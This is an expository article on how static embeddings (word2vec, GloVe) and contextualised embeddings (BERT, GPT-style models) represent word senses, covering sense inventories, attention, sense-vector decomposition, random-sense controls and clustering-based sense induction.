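# Static and contextualised word embeddings on word senses: what clustering and sense matching show about meaning

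## Word senses, word vectors and the question at issue

A word embedding is a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers, that represents a word in a computer program. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space, where words with related meanings tend to lie close together. Embeddings come in two kinds. A static embedding is a single vector for a word form, the same in every sentence; word2vec, GloVe and fastText are the best-known programs that make them. A contextualised embedding is a vector that a language model (a program that learns to predict words in text) computes for one occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, and the language models that came after it make contextualised embeddings.

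Many everyday words have several meanings. A static embedding gives such a word only one vector, so it cannot separate those meanings. The word's contextualised vectors often fall into groups that roughly follow its meanings, but researchers disagree about what this grouping shows.

### Senses and the dictionaries that list them

"Match" can mean a sports game or a stick for lighting a fire. Linguists call this homonymy, where one form has unrelated meanings. "Newspaper" can mean the printed pages or the organisation that produces them. This is polysemy, where the meanings are related. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (Garcia, 2021) gives both examples and notes that the border between the two is not always clear. Spanish "banco" means both a bench and a financial institution. These meanings share an origin, but most speakers don't know this. Garcia classifies meanings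 by whether present-day speakers would find them unrelated, whatever their history. Pronunciation is also ignored because the programs work on written text, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the advantage in a race count as one form.

A sense inventory is a fixed list of the senses of each word, usually from a dictionary. Dictionaries file those senses under a lemma, the form that covers all the inflected ones, so that "went" sits under "go". The standard inventory for English is WordNet, an online database from Princeton. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes how it groups words into sets of synonyms, each set standing for one sense, and gives most sets a gloss, a short definition. The noun "leaf" has three: the plant organ, the sheet of paper, and the hinged or detachable section of a table or door. (Miller calls any word with more than one sense polysemous, homonyms included, which is looser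 than the usage above.)

WordNet divides words into fine-grained senses. Its current open version lists ten senses of "bank" as a noun and eight as a verb. The river sense has the gloss "sloping land (especially the slope beside a body of water)", and the institution that takes deposits is a separate sense from the building it occupies. How finely an inventory divides a word is called its sense granularity, and it affects scoring. A program that treats the institution and its building as one sense makes an error under WordNet's divisions, though few readers would object. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025), a study of the definitions that language models write for ambiguous words, therefore used coarser clusters of WordNet senses to be sure of getting true homonyms.

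Testing a program against a sense inventory requires real text labelled with senses from that inventory. The usual source is SemCor, an English corpus whose words people labelled by hand with their WordNet senses. Miller describes the start of this work, on passages from the older Brown Corpus, and already thought the result too small to show the typical contexts of each sense. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) also objects that the labels in any such corpus commit the test to one way of dividing senses.

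### Why a static embedding gives "bank" one vector

Static embeddings rest on an old idea in linguistics, that words with similar meanings turn up in similar company. Word2vec turns this into a guessing game. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) set out two versions: one predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the quantity that skip-gram training tries to make as large as possible:

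$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{-c\le j\le c,\;j\neq 0}\log p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words in the training text and $c$ is how many words on each side count as neighbours. The probability of a neighbour $w_O$ given the word $w_I$ comes from their vectors:

$$p(w_O\mid w_I)=\frac{\exp\left(v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I}\right)}{\sum_{w}\exp\left(v'_{w}\cdot v_{w_I}\right)}$$

The dot product in the numerator is large when the two vectors point the same way. Training goes through the text and adjusts the vectors a little at a time to make the neighbours that actually occurred more probable. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which can be millions of words, so Mikolov and colleagues replace it with tasks that need less computation, such as telling a real neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random. Two words that occur with the same neighbours end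 up with similar vectors because both vectors have to give the same predictions.

The formula has one vector $v$ for "bank", and training adjusts it for every occurrence of the word, whether near "money" or near "river". Mikolov and colleagues interpret a vector trained this way as a summary of the contexts in which its word appears. For "bank", those contexts are a mixture of both uses, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result less formally as "a weird blend of the two". After training, the program looks up the vector without using the sentence, so every occurrence of "bank" gets the same vector unless a researcher adds a separate step that brings in the vectors of the surrounding words.

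### How a transformer computes a vector for each occurrence

BERT and its successors use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. In the sentence "She swims toward the bank", BERT's vector for "bank" depends partly on the other words, including "swims".

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, and this vector is static, like those in word2vec. The model then adds a vector that encodes the token's position. At this stage the vector for "bank" does not yet depend on whether the word refers to a river or to money.

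Then come the layers. In each layer the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which yields three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every token in the sentence, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the value vectors under those weights. For all tokens at once:

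$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in each key, and softmax produces the weights. This step is called attention. If "swims" gets a high weight, its value vector contributes heavily to the update for "bank". The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer. The model adds the result to the existing vector for "bank", which helps preserve information about the word itself, and then passes each token's vector separately through another small network.

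That is one layer, and its output is the input to the next. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 768 numbers per token, according to Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, and the larger has 24 layers with 1,024. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2020), in *Dynamic Contextualized Word Embeddings*, compress the whole procedure into a line:

$$h^{(k)}=c\left(e^{(k)},\,E^{(<k)},\,E^{(>k)}\right)$$

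The contextualised vector $h$ of the $k$-th word is a function of its own static vector $e$ and the static vectors of the words to its left and right.

Models differ in whether they use the last term in the formula, the right-hand context. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by picking 15 percent of the tokens at random, replacing most of them with a blank, and having the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. Models in the GPT family predict the next word, so their designers block attention to later text, which removes the right-hand context from the formula.

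Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, give the sentences "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". In BERT the two vectors for "bank" can differ. In a left-to-right model they must be identical, because the first five words are the same and the vector for "bank" cannot depend on later words. Such a model can distinguish the two senses here only at the words after "bank".

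### Reading off a vector and comparing two

A model with 12 layers produces 12 different vectors for each token, besides the static one it starts from, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Garcia takes the vectors from the last four layers and either joins them end to end or adds them up. Where the model has split a word into pieces, Garcia averages the vectors of the pieces. The practice of joining the last four layers goes back to Devlin and colleagues, who tried several ways of extracting vectors from BERT and got the best results with this one. It scored 96.1, against 94.9 for the last layer alone. But their task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, so the result is weak evidence for using the same method on word senses.

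The choice of layer affects how far apart a word's senses lie, at least in left-to-right models. Scott and colleagues measured the distance between the two vectors of a homonym in Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 64 layers. The median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. The amount of text matters as well. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026), a study of how people pronounce homophones, took its vectors from GPT-2 with a window of five words, the target word last, so any earlier cue would have been lost.

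The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The distances above are one minus the cosine.

In a small example with BERT, Lake and Murphy (2020, *Word meaning in minds and machines*) compared the top-layer vector of "bank" in three sentences with the vectors of four other words, each placed in the frame "She sees the ...".

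| Sentence | shore | beach | treasury | ATM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the bank. | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| She swims toward the bank. | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| She deposits it at the bank. | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

When the sentence contained "swims", the vector for "bank" moved towards "shore" and "beach" and away from the financial words, while "deposits" had the opposite effect. GPT-2 gave similar results for "bank". For "lead", however, its vector stayed closer to the "advantage" sense even in "She lifted the lead", where BERT's vector shifted towards the metal.

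A cosine of 0.60 means little on its own, and comparisons between cosines are more reliable. Scott and colleagues note that contextualised vectors can crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words have a high cosine, and that a few of the several hundred dimensions can dominate the result.

### Senses or cues

Garcia's test material includes the sentences "We're going to the airport by coach" and "That man was appointed as the new coach". If a model's vectors for "coach" in these sentences are far apart, one explanation is that the first represents a vehicle and the second a trainer. Another is that attention has mixed some of "airport" into the first vector and some of "appointed" into the second, without either vector encoding anything about vehicles or trainers. Both explanations predict the same low cosine similarity.

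The same doubt applies to the table. "Swims" is itself a water word, so a "bank" vector that had merely taken on some of its meaning might move towards "shore" anyway. Lake and Murphy acknowledge that the test is not extremely difficult and that it shows a shift towards the right meaning, not the meaning in any detail. They add that much simpler methods, such as averaging the static vectors of the neighbouring words, also disambiguate some words.

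In older work by Leacock, Towell and Voorhees, cited by Miller (1995), the general vocabulary of the topic was enough to pick the correct sense of a word about 80 percent of the time. A method can therefore score well on telling senses apart without representing what the word refers to.

A surface cue is a feature of the sentence that a program can use without working out what the target word means there. Nearby words are the most obvious example, but a tense or the word's position can also be a cue. One way to recognise a cue is to check whether it remains when the target word is removed. Garcia's material also includes "We're going to the airport by bicycle", where the target word has been replaced but "airport" remains, with whatever effect it had before.

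Scott and colleagues worried that their distances might reflect only a word's position in the sentence, so they measured the same word in reordered pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.22 for these pairs and 0.55 for homonyms, so position alone cannot account for the homonym result. But the reordered sentences contain exactly the same words, so the control does not test the effect of different context words, such as "airport" and "appointed".

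Research papers often assume the more generous explanation, that the vectors capture meaning in context. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) write this of *CoRe*, a model that handles both images and captions, in which "pitcher" can be a baseball player in one caption and a water jug in another. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* notes that the belief is widespread but that the support for it is usually indirect. People also use nearby words such as "airport" to understand "coach", and whether using cues can amount to grasping a meaning is a separate and partly philosophical question.

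Some kinds of study distinguish the two explanations better than others. Grouping a word's occurrences, or matching them to dictionary senses, does this poorly when each sense appears with different neighbouring words, because a method that tracked only those neighbours would also succeed. Static vectors provide a baseline here, since they show how well a program can do using neighbouring words when the target word's own vector never changes. Matching human ratings of how close two uses are in meaning requires more than sorting the uses correctly. Controlled sentences distinguish the explanations more directly. If "coach" and "bicycle" are placed in the same sentence about the airport, a vector made mostly of contextual cues should be nearly the same for both. In activation patching, researchers copy a model's internal vector from one sentence into its processing of another to test whether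 the vector affects what the model goes on to produce.

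## What static vectors can do with ambiguous words

A word's single static vector can contain information about each of its senses, and a program can take the sentence into account by adding the vectors of the neighbouring words. Researchers worked on both approaches from the 1990s until about 2018, when BERT and similar models made most of this work obsolete for practical purposes. The results still matter as the baseline for contextualised vectors.

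### The vector as a weighted sum of senses

The loose idea that a static vector blends a word's senses has an exact version. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, start from a thought experiment. Someone goes through a corpus and replaces "tie" with "tie1" wherever it means the garment and with "tie2" wherever it means a drawn match. A program then trains a vector for each new token and leaves all the other vectors alone. Arora and colleagues argue that the original vector for "tie" is roughly the sum of these sense vectors, each weighted by how often its sense occurs. For a word $w$ whose two senses occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times:

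$$v_w\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_1}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_2}$$

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the sense vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and that the first sense accounts for 80 percent of occurrences. The word's vector is then (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine with the common sense is about 0.97 and with the rare one about 0.24. Anyone who looked only at cosines might take this for a word with a single meaning, yet the rare sense is still there in the second coordinate. (Real sense vectors have hundreds of dimensions and need not be at right angles.)

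The formula follows from a simplified model of how text comes about. Each short window of text has a topic, which the model represents by a vector $c$ drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. The model then picks every word in the window independently, with probability

$$p(w\mid c)=\frac{\exp(c\cdot v_w)}{Z_c}$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A further assumption is that $Z_c$ depends almost entirely on the length of $c$ and hardly at all on its direction. Word order and grammar play no part.

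Under these assumptions, Arora and colleagues prove that one can calculate a word's vector from the vectors of the words around it. The calculation averages the vectors in each window that contains the word, averages the results over all such windows, and multiplies by a matrix that is the same for every word. The windows around "tie" divide into garment windows and match windows, so the overall average is the average of the two groups' averages, weighted by the number of windows in each group. Multiplying by a matrix preserves these weights, so the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of a vector for the garment sense and a vector for the match sense.

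The proof assumes that writers draw words at random from a topic, which they don't, so the tests are stronger evidence than the proof. Arora and colleagues first estimated the matrix from two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third from their contexts in Wikipedia. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix.

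Pseudowords can test whether an ambiguous word's vector is close to a sum of its senses' vectors. Each pseudoword is an invented word that replaces every occurrence of two randomly chosen words, which become its "senses" and have known vectors. When ten pairs were replaced this way, the GloVe vectors learned for the invented words had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77. The fit was only approximate even with ten pairs, where the squared error was 29 percent of the predicted vector's squared length.

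Real words are harder to test because no labelled corpus is large enough. Arora and colleagues instead built a vector for each sense from its WordNet definition and example sentences, then measured how close a combination of these sense vectors could come to the word's own vector. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three kinds of static embedding. A random vector in 300 dimensions would score about 0.1 against three sense vectors, so this is good evidence that the word's vector contains its senses. The test accepts any combination, not only the one that frequency predicts, so it provides no evidence about the weights.

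Beekhuizen, Armstrong and Stevenson (2021) examined whether the vectors of ambiguous words look different from those of other words. They compared 964 English words with one sense, 4,096 polysemous words and 355 homonyms. Some of the representations they tested, though not all, differed detectably between the three groups.

### Getting the senses back out

A sum does not determine its parts. The vector (0.8, 0.2) is 0.8 times (1, 0) plus 0.2 times (0, 1), but it is also 0.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.2 times (1, 1). To choose between such solutions, Arora and colleagues use the rest of the vocabulary. If "tie" has a garment sense, part of its vector should point in a direction that "trousers" and "blouse" share. Their method, sparse coding, searches for a limited stock of directions $A_1,\dots,A_m$ from which it can build every word's vector:

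$$v_w=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j+\eta_w$$

Each word may have at most five nonzero weights $\alpha$, and the search minimises the leftover errors $\eta$. About 2,000 directions worked best. Arora and colleagues call these directions atoms of discourse, and the words nearest to an atom show what it is about.

For "tie", the five atoms have these neighbours: "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "league"; "goalless" and "equaliser"; "wires" and "cables"; "operatic" and "soprano". The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues warn that the last atom or two often are. For "spring", one atom relates to car suspension and another to creeks. The other three have words for parts of the year, flowers, and humid or warm weather. All three arguably belong to the season, which WordNet would count as one sense. The atoms are topics, so they match dictionary senses only where each sense has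 its own topic. There are also far too few atoms to cover the many thousands of senses in WordNet.

A test that Arora and colleagues call the police lineup measures how much of this information is usable. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 WordNet senses and had students describe each sense with eight related words. For "bat", one such list included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". The program gets a word and 20 lists, most of which belong to other words, and has to pick the lists that describe the given word. When it picked four, 65 percent of its picks were correct, and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Random picking would be right about 18 percent of the time. Graduate students who had used English as a second language for seven to ten years did about as well as the program. The test uses no sentences, so the information must come from the static vectors alone, but vectors trained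 on neighbouring words should do best on lists of related words.

### Bringing in the neighbours

To decide whether a sentence uses the garment sense of "tie", a program needs the sentence as well as the knowledge that the sense exists. The simplest approach is to add or average the vectors of the words in the sentence. In the two-dimensional example, if the word with vector (0.8, 0.2) occurs next to a word with vector (0, 1), the sum is (0.8, 1.2), and the cosine with the rare sense rises from 0.24 to 0.83. Next to a word with vector (1, 0), the sum is (1.8, 0.2), which points almost exactly in the direction of the word's common sense. The ambiguous word contributes the same vector both times, so the difference comes entirely from its neighbours. This makes the method a good measure of how well cue words alone can identify a sense.

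Schütze (1998), in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination*, used this approach well before word2vec. The method has four steps:

1. Make a vector for each word by counting which other words occur near it. The vector for "suit" falls between the legal words and the clothing words.
2. For each occurrence of "suit", add up the vectors of the words in the passage, with less weight for words such as "idea" that turn up in documents of every kind. A passage with "law", "judge" and "statute" gets a vector on the legal side.
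3. Sort these passage vectors into clusters, and take the average of each cluster as a sense vector.
4. Assign a new occurrence to the sense vector nearest to its own passage vector.

The program uses no dictionary, so this is word sense induction. Schütze ran it on about 60 million words of New York Times text and tested it on text from other months. The test words were ten pseudowords, each made from two-word phrases such as "heart disease" and "reserve board", and ten real words with two main senses each. With the best way of building the vectors and two clusters per word, accuracy was 98.6 percent on the pseudowords and 80.8 percent on the real words. Always choosing the most common sense would have scored about 64 percent on the real words.

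Scores varied widely from word to word. "Suit" reached 95 percent, while "space" got 56, exactly its most-frequent-sense baseline. Schütze explains that the method relies on topic, and some senses aren't tied to a particular topic. Outer space comes up in articles about astronomy and rockets, but space in the sense of room can come up anywhere. The same goes for "train" in the sense of teaching. This also explains the pseudowords' high scores, since heart disease and the reserve board rarely appear in the same article. A test built from random pairs of words therefore makes telling senses apart look easier than it is.

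Despite these failures, methods that rely on surface cues could probably do better than 81 percent. Schütze points out that "interest in" usually signals attention and "interest on" a charge for borrowing. The preposition is a surface cue too, like a topic word, but it has little effect when a method adds up the vectors of all the words in a passage.

Kober, Weeds and colleagues (2017), in *One Representation per Word*, repeated the idea with word2vec vectors and finer senses. Their program is given a sentence containing a target word and has to find, among two to five others, the sentence that uses the word in the same sense. For a sentence about a "black smear campaign", the right answer is a sentence about "black hatred", and the wrong options include sentences about a black mood and black coffee. The sentences come from two dictionaries and SemCor. The program adds the target word's vector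 to those of the words around it and picks the option with the highest cosine similarity to the given sentence.

For nouns with five senses, and with four words of context on each side, this method was right 57 percent of the time. Random choice scored 19 percent. Counting the words that two sentences had in common scored 45 percent, so exact repetition of cue words accounts for most of the improvement over chance. With two senses, the method scored 73 percent, random choice 47 percent and counting shared words 62 percent. Kober and colleagues also tried adding only words with a direct grammatical link to the target, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. The results were almost the same as with a window of two words.

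Dictionary editors choose example sentences to make a sense obvious, which probably helps any method that uses cues. Garcia's sentences with "coach" and "bicycle", where only the target word changes, are a much harder test for such a method.

### Several vectors for each word

Another response to ambiguity was to give a word more than one vector. Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, clustered the contexts of each word, much as Schütze had, and made a separate vector from each cluster. "Bank" might then have one vector for its financial contexts and another for its river contexts. Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, added context from beyond the neighbouring words. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple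 Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, extended skip-gram so that it sorts each word's occurrences into senses while it trains the vectors. Their program also estimates how many senses each word has instead of using a fixed number. It processed nearly a billion words in under six hours on one machine.

These are still static embeddings in the sense that the program looks them up in a fixed set of stored vectors. For a word in a new sentence, it has to choose which of that word's vectors applies. It usually represents the neighbouring words as a vector, compares that vector with the centre of each of the word's clusters, and picks the nearest. The program therefore uses the neighbouring words to choose the sense, as in Schütze's method, and uses the stored sense vector only afterwards.

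Sense-specific vectors added nothing in the test by Kober and colleagues. They scored 53 percent on the five-sense nouns, against 57 percent for ordinary word2vec. The vectors came from a program that used a dictionary-like resource to label the sense of each occurrence before training. Supplying the sense labels at test time as well raised the score by only one point.

Sun, Rao and Ding (2017), in *A Simple Approach to Learn Polysemous Word Embeddings*, came to a similar result by another route. They represent word $i$ in a context $S$ by a weighted average of the ordinary static vectors $C_j$ of the words in that context:

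$$u=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}W_{ji}\,C_j$$

The weight $W_{ji}$ is the number of times the two words occur together in Wikipedia, divided by the product of their frequencies. In "I must stop by the bank for a quick withdrawal", "withdrawal" gets a high weight and "quick" a low one. The weighted average beat the vectors of Huang and colleagues and of Neelakantan and colleagues on most of the tests Sun and colleagues ran. In one of these tests, Stanford's Contextual Word Similarities (SCWS), people rate how alike two words are, each shown in a sentence. A program's score is the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and theirs. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the weighted average scored 62 and the best vectors from Neelakantan and colleagues scored 60.

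Many of the entries on this test scored within three points of each other. Arora and colleagues report 65.2 for their atoms and 65.7 for the vectors of Huang and colleagues. Ordinary skip-gram vectors, which do not use the sentences, scored 62.2.

### Assigning senses at random

*Coming to Your Senses* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2018) tested whether gains of this size show that embeddings with several vectors per word have captured word senses, and found that they do not. The gains had been the main evidence for that claim, on the reasoning that if separate sense vectors agree better with human similarity ratings than a single vector does, the senses must be the cause.

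When each word has several vectors, a program can score a pair of words in several ways. It can use the sentences in which the words appear to select the relevant vector for each, or it can compare every vector of one word with every vector of the other and average the cosines. If the vectors represent senses, selection should score higher because it ignores the irrelevant ones. In most earlier studies, though, averaging scored higher, and selection did worse than a single vector per word. This may be why the vectors of Huang and colleagues scored only 39 on SCWS when Sun and colleagues used selection, though the published score for those vectors with averaging was 62.8.

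Dubossarsky and colleagues then tested whether correct sense information improves scores on similarity tests. They trained word2vec on OntoNotes, a corpus of 1.5 million words with senses labelled by hand, once with a vector for each labelled sense and once with the labels removed. They did the same on Wikipedia text with pseudowords, where the correct "sense" is always known. The tests were SCWS and the older WordSim-353, for which people judged pairs of words without seeing them in sentences. Correct senses lowered the score in all six comparisons. On SCWS, the score fell from 64.0 to 62.6 with OntoNotes and from 64.3 to 55.2 with pseudowords made from random pairs of words. Part of the loss may come from dividing a word's occurrences among its senses, which leaves each vector with fewer examples to learn from. But the published models divide occurrences too, and their papers had reported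 gains.

Dubossarsky and colleagues explained the gains with a control experiment. They assigned each occurrence of a word to one of several "senses" at random, trained a vector for each, and scored the averages as before. Because the assignment was random, these vectors could not contain any information about senses. They ran this control on plain word2vec and on two published models, one by Li and Jurafsky and one by Mancini and colleagues. For the published models, they shuffled the model's own sense labels among each word's occurrences, so that the word kept the same number of senses in the same proportions. The table shows the score with one vector per word, followed by the score with several.

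| Model | Test | Model's own senses | Random senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | WordSim-353 | – | 70 → 69.8 |
| word2vec | SCWS | – | 65.7 → 67.3 |
| Li and Jurafsky | WordSim-353 | 61.0 → 67.8 | 60.5 → 68.2 |
| Li and Jurafsky | SCWS | 58.9 → 66.2 | 57.4 → 66.2 |
| Mancini and colleagues | WordSim-353 | 49.1 → 55.6 | 58.3 → 64.5 |
| Mancini and colleagues | SCWS | 57.2 → 62.1 | 62.4 → 65.2 |

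For Li and Jurafsky's model, random senses produced a slightly larger gain on both tests than the model's own senses did. With plain word2vec, the gain on SCWS is almost the same as the one Neelakantan and colleagues had reported, from 65.5 to 67.2.

Random senses do not always match the gains from real ones. They did not improve plain word2vec on WordSim-353, so the control does not explain the rise from 69.2 to 70.9 that Neelakantan and colleagues reported there. In the model by Mancini and colleagues, shuffling cut the SCWS gain from 4.9 points to 2.8. Some of that gain could be due to real senses, although the shuffled vectors still ended up with the higher score. Most of the improvement appears without real senses, so neither exception is enough to support the general argument.

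Why should random division help? Dubossarsky and colleagues suggest a statistical reason. Let $X_i$ be the vector that a sample of contexts gives for word $i$. The average similarity of two words over many samples is

$$E[X_iX_j]=E[X_i]\,E[X_j]+\operatorname{cov}(X_i,X_j)$$

A single vector per word estimates only the first term on the right and misses the covariance, the tendency of the two vectors to vary together. Splitting the text into portions, comparing the words within each portion and averaging the results would recover some of the covariance. This matches the experiment only loosely, because the averaging rule compares every portion of one word with every portion of the other, not just matching portions. Dubossarsky and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, and the control does not depend on it.

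They also measured the distance between the vectors of a single word. The vectors were far apart for pseudowords, whose senses are certainly different. The vectors in the two published models were closer together, as one would expect if each came from a more or less arbitrary portion of the word's occurrences.

Dubossarsky and colleagues say explicitly that none of this proves the published vectors failed to capture senses. They object to treating a better similarity score as evidence that the vectors learned senses. To support that inference, a researcher would have to show that the gain disappears, or at least shrinks a lot, when the program assigns the senses at random. The same check is useful for any method that replaces one vector with several, whatever model the vectors come from.

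### What replaced these methods

Contextualised embeddings removed the need to decide in advance how many vectors a word should have. Zhou and Bollegala (2021), in *Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy*, note that the older methods used rules of thumb to pick a word's vector for each sentence, whereas BERT computes one directly from the sentence. They still store sense vectors, but use BERT and SemCor's labels to turn GloVe's single vector for a word into one vector per WordNet sense. These vectors take little space to store, but choosing among them requires BERT's vector for the word in its sentence.

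Soper and Koenig (2022), in *When Polysemy Matters*, applied Reisinger and Mooney's idea of several vectors per word to BERT. They built several vectors for each of 825 verbs from BERT's vectors for its occurrences, grouped the verbs into classes, and compared these with classes that people had made by sorting the same verbs. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.74 with several vectors per verb, 0.40 when they averaged BERT's vectors into one, and 0.44 with a word2vec model that kept nouns and verbs apart. For example, using several vectors put "freeze" both with the cooking verbs and in a group with "stop" and "delay", while the averaged vector put it among verbs of violence such as "choke" and "smash". The advantage disappeared for finer groups derived from people's judgements of similarity, where word2vec scored 0.63 and the several BERT vectors 0.58.

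Soper and Koenig's random baseline consists of random vectors, so it does not show what would happen if each verb's occurrences were divided at random. Their result would probably hold under that control. Random portions of a verb's occurrences would have nearly the same average vector, so the verb would be assigned to one class, much as it was with the single averaged vector that scored 0.40.

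## Clustering occurrences and checking the clusters against senses

Word sense induction with BERT follows the same steps as Schütze's 1998 method, except that BERT supplies the vector for each occurrence. A researcher collects sentences that contain a word, extracts the word's contextualised vector from each, and runs an algorithm that sorts the vectors into clusters without information about senses. The sentences usually come from SemCor or another corpus that people have labelled with senses, so the researcher can compare the clusters with the labels.

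If the clusters match the sense labels, the vectors contain something that varies with sense, though it may only be information about nearby cue words. The vectors may still distinguish the senses even when the clusters don't match, because other differences between the sentences can affect the clustering more.

### From vectors to clusters

K-means is a common choice of algorithm. The researcher sets the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between each vector $x$ and the centre $\mu_j$ of its cluster $C_j$:

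$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Every dimension has equal weight in this sum. Suppose BERT's vectors for "indicate" differ more between past and present tense than between the verb's two senses. Splitting the occurrences by tense then gives a smaller sum than splitting them by sense, so k-means will tend to split them by tense. K-means also returns $k$ clusters even for a word with only one sense.

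Agglomerative clustering starts with each occurrence as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the chosen number remains.

Some studies set the number of clusters to the number of senses in the labelled data, which gives the algorithm part of the answer. A common alternative is to choose the number using the silhouette score. For one occurrence, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, ran k-means with every $k$ from 2 to 10 and kept the result with the highest average silhouette. The score needs at least two clusters, so this method cannot find that a word has only one sense.

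The silhouette also gives some idea of how cleanly a word divides into senses. "Rock" should be easy because its stone and music senses have little in common, while "book" as an object and "book" as its content are hard to separate. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used 56 words for which people had rated how similar the word's meaning was in different sentences. The silhouette of BERT's clusters correlated at 0.69 with how well the raters agreed about a word. That figure is probably a little high, because it comes from whichever of BERT's 12 layers did best on the same data.

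### Clustering substitutes instead of vectors

Another method clusters the words that a model suggests as replacements for the target word. Eyal, Sadde and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction*, applied it to the whole of English Wikipedia in four steps:

1. For each occurrence of a word, BERT lists the words most likely to stand in its place. The program removes very common words and the target word itself, reduces the rest to their lemmas, and keeps the top five.
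2. The program draws a network for the target word. Each substitute is a point, and the link between two substitutes is stronger the more often BERT suggested both for the same occurrence.
3. An algorithm searches the network for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Each group counts as a sense.
4. The program assigns an occurrence to the group that best overlaps with its five substitutes.

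For "bass", one group contains "fish", "perch" and "shark", and another contains "tenor", "baritone" and "soprano". An occurrence with the substitutes "tenor", "baritone", "lead", "opera" and "soprano" goes into the second group. The number of groups comes from the network, so nobody has to set it in advance.

Eyal and colleagues tested the result on 20 ambiguous words, with 100 Wikipedia passages for each. Two people labelled the passages without a list of senses and then named the program's clusters. The program scored 87.5 out of 100, while always choosing the most common sense scored 49.7. The naming step makes this a lenient test, because dividing one sense into several clusters did not lower the score. The program produced about seven clusters per word, and the annotators merged about two of them with others. The words were also chosen because they were ambiguous, so the program did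 not have to work out which words have several senses.

Another advantage of substitutes is that a program can easily remove grammatical information such as tense from them, which is much harder to do with a raw vector. *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns* (Amrami and Goldberg, 2018) gives the examples "I booked a flight" and "I am booking a flight", where the verb has one sense but two forms. A model will tend to suggest past-tense verbs for the first sentence and "-ing" forms for the second. Reducing the suggestions to lemmas makes the two lists comparable.

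### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

Papers on clustering often show a scatter plot with one point per occurrence, which means reducing 768 dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the directions in which the vectors vary most. Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, found that the top ten directions accounted for only 30 percent of the variation for the words "was", "one" and "is", so a plot of the top two leaves out most of the differences between occurrences.

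A clear gap on a PCA plot also exists in the full space, because PCA only discards dimensions and so cannot move points further apart. Two senses that overlap on the plot may still be well separated in a direction it omits, so the lack of a gap shows very little. Even a clear gap may not come from a difference in sense. In Yenicelik and colleagues' plots of "run", the colours mark nouns and verbs, so a clean division there could be grammatical.

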